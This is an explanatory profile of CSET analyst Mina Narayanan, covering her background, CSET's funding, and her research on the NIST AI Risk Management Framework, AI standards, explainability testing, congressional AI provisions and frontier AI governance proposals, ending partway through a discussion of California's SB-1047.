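# Mina Narayanan's career and work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

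## Education, government jobs and position at CSET

Mina Narayanan is a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. According to her CSET staff biography, she works on AI governance and safety. Her narrower focus is US AI governance, specifically standards for AI, how organisations manage its risks, and evaluations, which are tests of an AI system's behaviour, performance or safety. Before CSET, she studied software engineering and public policy and held two federal jobs. Based on the biography's descriptions, neither job appears to have been in AI policy.

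### Degrees and federal jobs

Narayanan holds a Bachelor of Software Engineering from Auburn University, with a minor in political science, and a Master of Science in Public Policy and Management from Carnegie Mellon University. The biography lists her federal jobs in order but gives no years for them or for her degrees.

The first was at the National Institute of Nursing Research, the part of the US National Institutes of Health that funds research on nursing and patient care. She used topic modelling there to analyse research portfolios, the sets of projects a funder supports.

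Topic modelling is a statistical way of sorting many texts by subject without reading them all. The analyst supplies the texts and usually chooses the number of topics, and the program looks for groups of words that tend to appear together. Suppose an institute has 2,000 grant summaries and an analyst asks for two topics. One topic might give high probabilities to "pain", "opioid" and "fatigue", and the other to "caregiver", "dementia" and "home". A person then reads the words and names the topics, calling the first symptom management and the second family care.

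In the best-known version, latent Dirichlet allocation, every text is a mixture of topics and every topic is a list of words with probabilities. For example, the summary of a grant to study pain in people with dementia who live at home might be 60 percent symptom management and 40 percent family care. If "pain" has a probability of 0.10 in the first topic and 0.01 in the second, it should make up 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064 of the words in the summary, or about one word in sixteen. In practice, the program starts from the word counts and searches for the mixtures and probabilities that best account for them. Once each grant has its mixture, the institute can add up the shares to see roughly how much of its money goes to each subject. However, two projects that study the same thing in different words can be assigned to different topics, and changing the number of topics also changes the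 results.

Her second federal job was at the State Department's Bureau of Consular Affairs, where she monitored developments in international child abduction cases and prepared correspondence about them. In these cases, one parent has typically taken a child to another country, or kept the child there, in breach of the other parent's custody rights. Her title was program analyst, according to the notes for her March 2024 interview on the podcast AI, Government, and the Future, *Assessing Risks and Setting Effective AI Standards with Mina Narayanan* (2024). The notes also list her as a technology specialist at an organisation called Analytics for Advocacy at the time of the interview, a role her CSET biography omits.

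### Dates and titles at CSET

Neither the biography nor the other documents cited here give the date Narayanan joined CSET, but she was there by late September 2022. The earliest dated document that places her there is a set of comments that CSET (2022) sent to a federal agency on 29 September, which lists her as the contact for questions. Similar comments from CSET (2022), dated 29 April, name no staff member. An archived copy of CSET's team page from January 2022 shows 14 people and does not include her, but this is weak evidence that she joined later, since CSET counted 53 full-time staff in its report on its first three years and most of them were missing from the page too. CSET's newsletter that month advertised openings for several research analysts.

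The podcast notes from March 2024 list Narayanan as a research analyst of AI assessment. She was still a research analyst in November 2025, when she and three co-authors published CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a study of proposals for governing advanced AI. Newsweek gave her the same title in spring 2026, as did her research group's web page, CSET's *Assessment*, in June. In July 2026, CSET's staff directory, *Our Team*, listed her as a senior research analyst "focused on AI Standards and Testing". She was probably promoted in the first half of 2026 or early that summer, but the month is uncertain because organisations do not always update their web pages promptly.

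### CSET and its donors

CSET began work in January 2019 with funding from one donor, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose own funds come mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years, filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Open Philanthropy added $42 million in 2021, and CSET announced at the time that this took its total funding for 2019 to 2025 past $100 million. Dewey Murdick, then the director, said that this kind of funding let researchers choose important topics without being tied to the deliverables of short projects.

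The centre studies emerging technology and its consequences for security, focusing on AI but also covering biotechnology and cybersecurity. Its 2023 annual report lists 63 full-time staff and more than 600 engagements with decision-makers that year (CSET, 2023). According to CSET's *Who We Are*, its analysts can draw on nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis and a service that translates foreign-language documents on AI into English. CSET also runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, which turns its data into public tools, including a collection of AI laws that Narayanan has used in her research. Helen Toner is now CSET's executive director.

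CSET's donors now include technology companies, which matters because Narayanan writes about AI companies. The 2023 annual report lists foundations and individuals but no technology companies. CSET's *Funding Policy* has a longer list. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor of $10 million or more, but Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is now listed as giving between $1 million and just under $10 million. Apple, Microsoft, Google Research and the AI data company Scale AI each gave between $15,000 and $199,999, and the chipmaker Nvidia gave less than $15,000. A safety fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, gave between $200,000 and $499,999. Murdick had written in the 2023 report that CSET would diversify its funding the following year.

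CSET follows Georgetown's conflict-of-interest rules and has some of its own. Employees must tell their managers about outside interests that overlap with their work. CSET keeps these disclosures in a register and reviews them regularly and whenever a new project starts. A manager can require a notice in the report or take a researcher off the project. According to the policy, the research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and the staff's own ideas. These rules are sensible, but an outsider can check only part of them, because the register is internal and the donor list gives brackets without showing which gift pays for which project. A reader therefore can't tell from the list whether company money supported anything Narayanan has written. The company gifts on the list are small compared with Open Philanthropy's.

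### AI assessment and voluntary standards

Narayanan works in Assessment, one of five lines of research into which CSET divided its work in 2023. The other four dealt with how governments can use AI, how the United States competes in technology, the AI workforce, and how countries such as China acquire technology. Assessment grew out of a plan in the three-year report to expand work on "testing and standards" from 2022. The planned research covered when AI systems work well, when they fail, how to predict or prevent failures, and what developers and users would need to test the systems properly from early design through to operation.

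CSET's description of this line of research is based on the premise that AI systems are "failure-prone, unreliable, and opaque". That wording appeared in the 2023 annual report and was still on the website in 2026, by which time the systems had become far more capable. The description lists standards, testing procedures, best practices, regulation, auditing and certification as remedies. A standard is an agreed specification or procedure that lets different parties measure or build things in the same way. Without one, two vendors can both report that their hiring software is 95 percent accurate but mean different things, because one tested on last year's applicants and the other on a hand-picked sample. A shared standard makes their results comparable and lets an auditor check whether each vendor ran the test as it said it did. A buyer who can't repeat the work can then learn the auditor's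 finding from a certificate.

The Assessment research includes a report that sorts real AI incidents into six mechanisms of harm. For another report, Kyle Miller, Mia Hoffmann and Rebecca Gelles reviewed more than 250 scientific papers and identified seven ways researchers use AI models whose internal parameters they can download. Narayanan's own work has leaned towards standards and related procedures. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023), including Heather Frase, then a CSET senior fellow on AI assessment, studied how finance, medical devices and three other fields had developed standards, and drew lessons for AI.

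The federal agency central to this work is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, which develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance. NIST's *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary Report* notes that a statute makes the agency responsible for advancing research on how to measure and assess AI, including testing methods, data standards and best practices. Companies don't have to follow NIST's AI guidance, but lawmakers and regulators who need a technical basis for a rule often use one that already exists, so comments on a voluntary draft can end up influencing a binding rule. For example, New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial firms built on an earlier NIST framework, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's notice *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment*.

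### Whose view a CSET publication expresses

Narayanan has done very little of her work at CSET alone, and how much of it can be attributed to her depends on the type of publication.

Narayanan wrote *AI Governance at the Frontier* with Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Ngor Luong, and its conclusions are theirs jointly. The report does not say who did what, except that Luong contributed while still at CSET. It thanks twelve people for feedback, including Toner, so colleagues and management had input before publication. Joint authorship is usual for research analysts, Narayanan's former grade. A CSET advertisement for the role, reposted by a recruitment site, says that analysts review literature, build and analyse datasets, and co-author publications under the supervision of research leads. This general description does not show who led any particular report, and Narayanan is listed first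 on several.

When a federal agency invites public comment on a draft or publishes a request for information, CSET responds as an institution. *Comment to NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework*, the web version of its September 2022 comments, names no CSET author and refers to revisions that "CSET views as substantial improvements." The copy sent to NIST lists Narayanan as the contact, which shows that she handled the submission but not which recommendations she wrote or agreed with. Some recommendations came partly from outside CSET. Footnotes credit the points on environmental costs and on measuring computing power to work with Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. CSET attributes a few other documents to teams within the center, such as the February 2024 response to a NIST request by its Assessment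 and CyberAI groups.

When CSET staff publish op-eds elsewhere, CSET presents them on its website as the analysis of the staff who wrote them, as it did with the Newsweek article on innovation and regulation by Narayanan and CSET senior fellow Matthias Oschinski. CSET needs some distance from these articles because its funding policy says that it is nonpartisan and does not "advocate for policies". The same policy allows publications to include researchers' assessments of what would serve security interests. CSET's comments to NIST repeatedly use the words "we recommend", and in a 2025 op-ed in The Hill, Ji, Venkatram and Narayanan cautioned against a proposal then before the Senate. CSET seems to rule out only lobbying, which it says it does not do for specific actions, and to leave positions on pending bills to named members of staff.

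Narayanan co-wrote all four op-eds on her biography page. The statements there that are hers alone are mainly from interviews, including the March 2024 podcast and comments to reporters at GZERO Media, Defense One and TechCrunch. In the press pieces, journalists chose the questions and which parts of her answers to print.

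## 2022 to 2024: putting AI risk frameworks and standards into practice

By 2022, companies, governments and researchers had published dozens of guides to building and using AI responsibly. An organisation that wanted to follow one had to choose among them and decide which staff should do what. Most of Narayanan's early work at CSET dealt with that problem, and much of it focused on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the voluntary guidance that NIST was then drafting for organisations that build or use AI.

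### CSET's comments on the draft AI RMF

The AI RMF divides risk management into four functions, which CSET later explained in the introduction to a template for applying the framework. "Govern" covers the policies, lines of responsibility, staff and money that the other functions depend on. "Map" means establishing the context, such as what a system is for, who uses it and how it might cause harm. "Measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding which risks to treat first and treating them. Each function has categories, which are actions, and subcategories, which are the outcomes of those actions. For example, an organisation achieves the outcome Measure 2.4 by monitoring how a system behaves in use. Much of this work recurs over a system's life, so a team might assess the system's likely impact during design and again after deployment.

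NIST released a second draft in 2022, along with an online playbook of suggested actions. The playbook then covered only two of the four functions, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*. In the September comments that list Narayanan as the contact, CSET welcomed several changes that matched its own recommendations, including the decision to put the govern function first. It then asked for more:

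- NIST should count other AI systems among the "actors" in a system's surroundings, because AI systems that interact could damage each other or create new safety problems.
- It should consider the environmental costs of AI, such as the energy that large-scale development uses.
- It should stop pairing terms such as "valid and reliable". The draft defined accuracy in that passage but never validity, and CSET thought that pairs would confuse engineers and hide tensions between other qualities.
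- It should use the same names for the stages of an AI system's life throughout, since the names in an appendix did not match those in a diagram.

CSET criticised the playbook most sharply, calling it "not actionable enough". The suggested action under Map 2.1, which deals with defining a system's task, mostly restated the desired outcome. Many of the documentation questions were about whether an organisation had done something, which doesn't help staff who don't know how to do it. CSET suggested that NIST name a concrete unit for measuring computing power, such as the number of arithmetic operations, and offer sample benchmarks.

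NIST released the final framework in January 2023. It contains, almost word for word, three passages that CSET had drafted: one on how often AI systems need maintenance as data and models drift, one on human bias in thinking about a system's purpose, and one on the concerns of senior managers and boards. It also has a subcategory on environmental impact. However, NIST kept "valid and reliable" and other pairs. The borrowed passages are minor, but the match in wording is good evidence that NIST used CSET's comments.

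### A guide to choosing a framework

In June 2023, Narayanan and Christian Schoeberl, then a data research analyst at CSET, published *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks*. The paper sorts more than 40 free frameworks so that organisations can find one that suits them. It covers process frameworks, which set out tasks for people to do, and leaves out technical tools such as software that tests a model.

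They sorted each framework by its user and its focus. The users are development and production teams, which include engineers, data scientists and product managers, and governance teams, which include executives and board members. A framework can focus on a system's components, such as its data and models, on the stages of its lifecycle from design to retirement, or on characteristics such as fairness and privacy, and many combine these. For example, a data scientist who wants to document a dataset from the design stage onwards would look under development teams, then components and lifecycle. They might pick *Datasheets for Datasets*, a set of questions about where data came from and how to use it.

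Counting the frameworks named in the matrix gives these totals:

| Focus | Development and production teams | Governance teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Components only | 4 | 0 |
| Lifecycle only | 0 | 7 |
| Characteristics only | 5 | 9 |
| Components and lifecycle | 3 | 5 |
| Components and characteristics | 2 | 4 |
| Lifecycle and characteristics | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 31 |

Four of the fourteen combinations are empty, three of them for development teams. Narayanan and Schoeberl suggest that governance teams have no components-only framework because taking a system apart requires more technical knowledge than most managers have. Lifecycle frameworks may suit managers better because building, changing or removing a system often needs their approval. They advise an organisation whose combination is empty to blend existing frameworks or write its own.

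More than half of the frameworks deal with characteristics. The authors think this is partly because an organisation can easily endorse a value such as fairness without acting on it, and they warn of "ethics washing", in which an organisation professes values for show. They suggest that writers of new frameworks consider components or the lifecycle instead.

The gaps may partly reflect how the authors searched. They started from three frameworks about documenting data, models or AI services and followed the citations to and from each. They added frameworks that colleagues recommended or that eight AI newsletters mentioned between January 2021 and June 2022. They excluded regulation and formal standards, many of which cost money to read. A different starting point could have filled some of the empty cells. The matrix shows who might use a framework and for what, but not whether the framework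 reduces harm.

Narayanan published a summary of the guide under her name alone in August 2023, on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

### A profile for an invented hospital

NIST expects organisations to adapt the AI RMF through profiles, which are versions of the framework for a particular organisation, sector or use. In 2023, CSET's Assessment team published the *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* without naming individual authors. The template borrowed parts of its layout from cybersecurity profiles and a Pentagon guidebook on test plans. In July 2024, NIST released a profile for generative AI by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues.

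Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that reads a patient's symptoms and vital signs on arrival and suggests how urgently the patient needs care. Hospital staff could fill in the template as follows.

**Background and audience.** The staff write that the tool will advise triage nurses on adult patients and that children are out of scope. They have not bought the tool yet, so they choose a target profile, which describes how the hospital ideally wants to manage risks, over a current profile, which describes today's risks and safeguards. The profile is for the nurses, the IT department and the managers who will approve the purchase.

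**Management and schedule.** The staff list everyone with a stake in the tool, including patients, who do not use it themselves. They authorize the chief medical officer to accept risks, and set decision points before purchase, before live use and at each yearly review. Each decision point needs entrance and exit criteria, a list of resources and a written record.

For example, the hospital might run the tool for eight weeks without showing nurses its suggestions. Doctors later judge that 200 of the patients in that period needed urgent care. The nurses spotted 184 of them, so the tool must have spotted at least 184 to pass. It spotted 188. But 30 of the 200 patients spoke little English, and the tool spotted only 22 of these, while the nurses spotted 27. The tool would pass an exit criterion based on the overall count, so the hospital also needs a minimum for this group.

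The staff rate the AI RMF's subcategories as low, medium or high priority for each role. In CSET's own example for a system operator, monitoring a system in use (Measure 2.4) is high priority, testing it in conditions like those of its real setting (Measure 2.3) is medium, and checking that studies with human subjects protect those people and represent the relevant population (Measure 2.2) is low. These ratings could suit a triage nurse, but the team that runs the trial should probably rate Measure 2.2 as high, since a trial with few patients who speak little English could have missed the tool's weakness.

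**Use cases and next steps.** The staff describe how a nurse would use the profile during an ordinary shift and explain why they chose that case. They then plan to test the profile with nurses, set dates for updating it and decide which results would require an earlier update.

CSET's template is more practical than the playbook CSET criticised, because it makes an organisation attach names and decision points to general advice. But the hospital still has to choose the tests and pass marks, which is the hardest part. A careless hospital could fill in every heading and still approve a bad tool.

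### Lessons from older standards

Heather Frase, who has since left CSET, led its research on AI assessment in 2023. She reviewed the framework guide. That November, she and Narayanan published a report on standards with Karson Elmgren, a former CSET analyst, and Alexandra Seymour, formerly of the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.

*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws on five workshop sessions that CSET and CNAS ran between July and October 2022. Speakers presented case studies of standards in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices to participants from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. The paper presents six lessons from the discussions and makes 11 recommendations.

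They give two main reasons why AI standards have been slow to appear. People disagree on what counts as AI, which makes it hard to agree on measures. The technology also changes quickly and has very different uses, so a standard written for one kind of model may soon be out of date, and a test strict enough for online shopping may be far too weak for weapons. Standards can take years even in more settled fields. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010.

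The authors took from banking the idea that one organisation's failure can spread to others. An international committee of bank supervisors uses five indicators, including a bank's size and how easily others could replace it, to identify banks whose collapse would threaten the financial system. AI has a similar problem because many products can depend on one model. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 supported applications from Instacart and Snapchat, so a flaw in it could reach the users of both. The authors recommended that operators of critical infrastructure publish similar indicators for their AI systems in AI RMF profiles.

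One standard sets a permitted range for certain debts, and a speaker at the banking session said that banks usually choose the riskier end because it is more profitable. The authors conclude that if a standard allows a range of values and businesses gain from one end, most will choose it.

Medical devices show why approval shouldn't be permanent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a device more quickly if it closely resembles one already on the market. Device B may be approved because it resembles A, C because it resembles B, and D because it resembles C, even though D has little in common with A, the only one that went through full testing. Specialists call this "predicate creep". The authors thought the problem would be worse for AI, because developers often modify their models and researchers have a limited understanding of how changes in training data or model size affect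 them. Even an unmodified system can behave differently in a new setting. They therefore wanted agencies to specify which changes should trigger a new test, and asked NIST to study how small changes add up.

They also question the Pentagon's practice of requiring more thorough testing for its most expensive programmes. They argue that cost is a poor guide to the danger of AI because a cheap system that misidentifies objects or gives bad advice can still do serious harm.

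Narayanan and her coauthors learned from OSHA that a regulator can separate help from punishment. OSHA funds free visits to small businesses by consultants who don't report violations to inspectors, and it suspends inspections until the consultation ends. They asked Congress to create a pilot office in the Commerce Department that would help companies prepare for AI rules in a similar way. Their paper came out a month after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and they tied several recommendations to the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so those recommendations could no longer become policy through it.

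### Whether voluntary guidance has any force

A company can ignore the AI RMF without legal penalty, or adopt it on paper and change nothing. This is a serious objection to much of the work described above, and the warning about ethics washing is a partial admission of it.

Narayanan and colleagues reply that governance does not always need a regulator. One example is LEED, a green building standard run by a private nonprofit. Developers adopted it without any legal requirement, partly to advertise their buildings and partly because efficient buildings cost less to run. One study found that LEED buildings produced 50 percent less greenhouse gas from water use than conventional ones, but only 5 percent less from transport. Narayanan and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the link between LEED and environmental outcomes is weaker than people had thought.

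Their other main example is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. By the authors' count, 72 of the 98 countries it had listed made reforms and came off the lists. They wanted the United States to propose to the G7 group of large democracies a similar body for AI, which would list companies as well as countries.

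Neither example transfers easily to AI. An efficient building saves its owner money, whereas a developer that delays a model for safety tests may lose customers to a rival. The Task Force's member countries also apply extra checks, and sometimes countermeasures, to the highest-risk countries on its lists, so the harm to those countries isn't only reputational. An AI blacklist would probably need similar consequences to be as effective.

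The more convincing answer is that governments can later give voluntary standards force by requiring them in contracts, as they have with LEED for public buildings, or by writing them into law, as New York did when it built on NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework. Narayanan and her co-authors present voluntary measures as one mechanism among several, and they propose a compliance office on the assumption that regulation may follow. Mueller and Yoo (2026) go further in *Taking Standards Seriously*, arguing that private, voluntary standards are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI, because practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach.

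### Submissions and a podcast in 2024

CSET continued to advise the government in 2024. In February, it sent NIST a set of recommendations in response to a request connected with Biden's executive order. Later that year, it responded to a Commerce Department request for information (Federal Register, 89 FR 27411). Narayanan's biography page links to both responses, though CSET submitted them as an institution.

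In a March 2024 podcast interview for the consulting firm Corner Alliance, Narayanan discussed the difficulty of assessing AI systems and managing their risks, which was also the subject of her written work in this period.

### The AI RMF in 2026

The framework is still in its first version, and OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes it as non-binding. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency is revising the framework and released a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure. Narayanan and her co-authors had asked for AI guidance in that field in 2023, but nothing shows that NIST was responding to them.

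The revision is partly political. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The climate change instruction could affect the environmental material that CSET had wanted, depending on how broadly NIST interprets it.

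In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST's main AI page, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, but at the end of September it still listed the AI RMF under its old name.

The problem that Narayanan worked on in 2022 and 2023 persists. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, another CSET brief, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) found that organisations still struggle to bring AI into their work and that useful research gets lost among so many efforts. Narayanan and her co-authors had complained in 2023 that NIST took four years to update its cybersecurity framework, a pace they considered too slow for AI. By mid-2026 the AI RMF was more than three years old, and NIST had not finished its first revision. NIST is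 trying to write standards faster through a pilot programme called Zero Drafts, which gathers comments early. The programme's first draft, on documenting datasets and models, was open for comment until 16 September 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*.

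## 2025 and 2026: research on AI evaluations, laws and governance proposals

Narayanan's early work at CSET was mostly about how organisations could use guidance on AI. From 2025 she spent more time studying what others had written about AI. In four projects, she and her co-authors sorted research papers, acts of Congress, a large archive of governance documents and five proposals for governing advanced AI.

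### Whether explanations help anyone

In February 2025, Narayanan, Christian Schoeberl and the machine learning researcher Tim G. J. Rudner published *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* through CSET. The paper examines how researchers check that AI systems are explainable and interpretable. These overlapping terms describe how far people can understand a system's workings or outputs. Policymakers often list both among the qualities of a responsible system, and NIST kept them as a pair in the AI RMF.

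The authors reviewed papers on recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films, products or posts, because these systems often come with explanations. They studied researchers' tests because developers don't always publish their own and may adopt researchers' methods. The papers described explainability and interpretability in varying ways and did not clearly separate the two, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Putting Explainable AI to the Test"*. The authors also found five approaches to evaluation, which a film recommender can illustrate. The app suggests *Blade Runner* to a viewer with the note "because you watched *Alien*", and its designers could test such notes in these ways:

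- **Case study:** look at a few viewers and check whether their notes make sense.
- **Comparative evaluation:** run the recommender and a rival system on the same viewing histories.
- **Parameter tuning:** change a setting, such as how many past films count, and see how the results change.
- **Survey:** ask viewers whether the notes were clear or useful.
- **Operational evaluation:** observe what viewers do with the notes in ordinary use.

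Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner distinguish system correctness, which means that designers built a system to their specifications, from system effectiveness, which means that it works as intended in the real world. Suppose the designers of a film recommendation system specified that the note with each suggestion must name the film in the viewer's history that did most to raise the suggestion's score. *Blade Runner* scores 4.6 out of 5 for one viewer. Deleting *Alien* from the history lowers that score to 3.9, while deleting any other film leaves it at 4.4 or higher, so a note that names *Alien* is correct. But a flatmate chose *Alien*, and the viewer disliked it, so the note doesn't help the viewer decide what to watch.

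To test effectiveness, the service could show 1,000 viewers its suggestions with notes and another 1,000 the same suggestions without them. If 610 people in one group and 605 in the other later say they chose well, there is no good evidence that the notes helped, even if every note was correct.

The papers strongly favoured tests of correctness. According to CSET's summary of the report, *Report Finds Gaps in AI Explainability Testing, Calls for Stronger Evaluation Standards* (Werner, 2025), case studies appeared in 88 percent of the papers and comparative evaluations in 63 percent, and both mainly test correctness. Surveys appeared in 19 percent and operational evaluations in 4 percent. The shares overlap because many papers combined approaches. The low share of operational evaluations is probably more worrying than the low share of surveys, since people can say in a survey that they like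 an explanation that doesn't help them make decisions.

The paper says more research is needed to learn whether the pattern holds outside recommendation systems and how much researchers' habits influence developers.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is wider. Ashley Suh, Hosea Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found 18,254 papers on explainable AI through a keyword search, used more keywords to select those with claims about people, and read the selected papers by hand. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), they reported that only 126 of the 18,254 papers, or 0.7 percent, included tests of their explanations on people, compared with the 30 or 40 percent Suh had expected.

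The 0.7 percent figure somewhat understates how often researchers test their claims, because the total includes papers that never claimed people would understand the system. Of the papers that did, about half tested the claim. CSET's figures cover a single application and count surveys separately from other tests, so they are not directly comparable with the Lincoln Laboratory figures. Still, both teams found that many researchers who offer explanations never check whether anyone can use them.

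Narayanan, Schoeberl and Rudner advised policymakers to invest in standards for safety evaluations and in staff who can judge whether an evaluation suits its purpose. That seems right, because if a law required only that AI be "explainable", the film service could comply with notes that don't help anyone.

### AI in acts of Congress

Narayanan's next project used AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, a collection of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory maintains. Arnold, Schiff and other researchers at CSET and Purdue University, a group that does not include Narayanan, introduced the archive in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. Each entry has a summary and tags for where people would use the AI, how the document governs it, the risks and harms the document covers, and the incentives it gives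 people to comply.

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, July 2025) analyses 147 documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. In the second part of the analysis, Narayanan and Rathinam call these "147 AI-related laws", but an AGORA document can be a single section of a law. Of these documents, 111 come from National Defense Authorization Acts, the large annual laws that authorise military spending. The other 36 come from 19 laws, some mainly about subjects such as energy conservation or airport operations. Since Congress passes one defence act a year, the whole set comes from about two dozen laws.

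The Emerging Technology Observatory says the analysis contradicts the conventional wisdom about Congress by showing that it has enacted many AI provisions. The count is accurate, but it is weak evidence of how strictly Congress governs AI. The most common field of application was the military and public safety. One provision told the Pentagon's chief AI officer to design a pilot programme for managing aerial refuelling, and another told the Director of National Intelligence to draft a policy on AI tools that need no coding.

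The second part of the analysis, also on the Emerging Technology Observatory's website, covers what the provisions do. Most commission studies, fund research or training, bring people together, call for evaluations, or order agencies to write further governance documents. The evaluations are often loose. They include conformity assessments, which check that a system in use meets earlier expectations, and impact assessments, which predict a system's consequences before deployment. Few provisions set performance requirements for AI systems, and few create pilots or new institutions.

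About twice as many documents deal with risks as with harms. In AGORA, a risk-related concept is a characteristic that makes a system more or less risky, such as bias or poor security, and a harm is a real-world consequence, such as an injury. Security was the most common risk, followed by reliability and safety. The most common harms were to health or safety, to rights or liberties, and to infrastructure.

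Narayanan and Rathinam suggest that Congress may have been more interested in using AI than in dealing with its downsides. Their cautious wording is justified because three-quarters of their documents come from defence acts. These acts cover what the armed forces should buy and study, so they naturally contain more about adoption than about problems such as discrimination in hiring. The analysis also leaves out failed bills, so it can't show whether members of Congress lacked interest in stricter rules or lacked the votes to pass them.

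### Using a language model to read the archive

People could read 147 documents, but AGORA has many more. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) reports a trial of a faster method. Narayanan is the fourth of nine authors. The project is part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose researchers worked with her and Adrian Thinnyun, also of CSET.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a project that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to classify more than 950 documents. The model scores how fully each document covers each of 24 kinds of risk and 14 sectors of the economy. Before choosing it, the team gave six documents to five large language models and six human reviewers and compared their answers.

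The current scale has three points, for no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage. A bill that mentions hospitals once in a list would get a low score for health care. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a later paper that reuses the scores, defines good coverage as clear and specific references with several sentences of description. The team started with five points and cut them to three to make scoring more reliable, according to a newsletter summary (learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*).

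| | Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Governance failure; security vulnerabilities and attacks; lack of transparency or interpretability | AI welfare and rights; risks from multiple AI agents; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Sectors | Public administration; scientific research and development; national security | Accommodation, food and other services; arts and entertainment; real estate |

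The pilot found a gap in coverage of multiple agents, even though CSET had raised the dangers of interacting AI systems with NIST in 2022. Transparency and interpretability were among the topics that lawmakers and standard-setters covered most, but judging by the explainability study, researchers rarely test these qualities on users.

The team published an expanded version in April 2026, with Narayanan again listed fourth, this time among thirteen authors. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's announcement, it covers more than 1,000 documents and adds information on the stages of an AI system's life, each document's legislative status and the types of AI system it covers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reported that documents mentioned risks most often when discussing a system's deployment and operation, and less often when discussing data collection. A rule that applies only from deployment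 can come too late to prevent some problems, such as a hiring model learning from biased records.

The map is useful for finding documents and spotting possible gaps, but six documents are a small basis for trusting a model's work on a thousand. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the patterns as indicative and says a systematic validation study is still under way. Most of the documents are from the United States. The scores measure how extensively a document covers a subject, so a long passage in a failed bill can score higher than one binding sentence in a statute.

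### Five proposals for frontier AI

*AI Governance at the Frontier*, the November 2025 report by Narayanan, Ji, Venkatram and Luong, covers far fewer documents in much more detail. At CSET, Ji works on cybersecurity and AI, and Venkatram works on biotechnology. The authors wanted to help policymakers compare proposals without first having to pick one. They looked for each proposal's assumptions, the conditions that must be true for it to work.

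They chose five proposals from different kinds of organisation, nearly all aimed at frontier AI, which means systems with capabilities at or slightly beyond the current cutting edge:

- **Industry:** OpenAI's account of its own approach to frontier risk, from October 2023.
- **Civil society:** *Zero Trust AI Governance*, from August 2023, in which Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for strict enforcement and more accountability for companies. It is the exception that does not focus strictly on frontier AI.
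- **Academia:** *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 preprint by 24 authors, some of them from think tanks and technology companies, who proposed safety standards, disclosure to regulators and possibly licences.
- **State government:** SB-1047, a California bill from 2024.
- **Federal government:** a short framework by Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, from April 2024, on extreme risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons.

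The authors asked four questions about each proposal: why to govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. They left out "when" because the proposals rarely specified an order of steps.

They then derived three further questions from the answers. The first, based on the reason for governing, is which risks matter and who should have primary oversight. The second, based on comparing "who" with "how", is whether the people given tasks exist and can carry them out. The third, based on comparing "how" with "why" and "what", is whether the tools would achieve the aim. The answers to these three questions are the assumptions, and an assumption counts as shared if at least two proposals depend on it.

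### SB-1047 and the off switch

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB-1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Its purpose was to reduce the risks of frontier AI while promoting innovation and fair access. The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

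The "what" included the development and use of models above a threshold of computing power, and access to the computers used to train them. The "who" and "how" were more detailed. Developers would have to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut their models down fully. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify customers, assess whether they were training a covered model and be able to end their access. A state agency would update the definition of a covered model, and the attorney general could sue.

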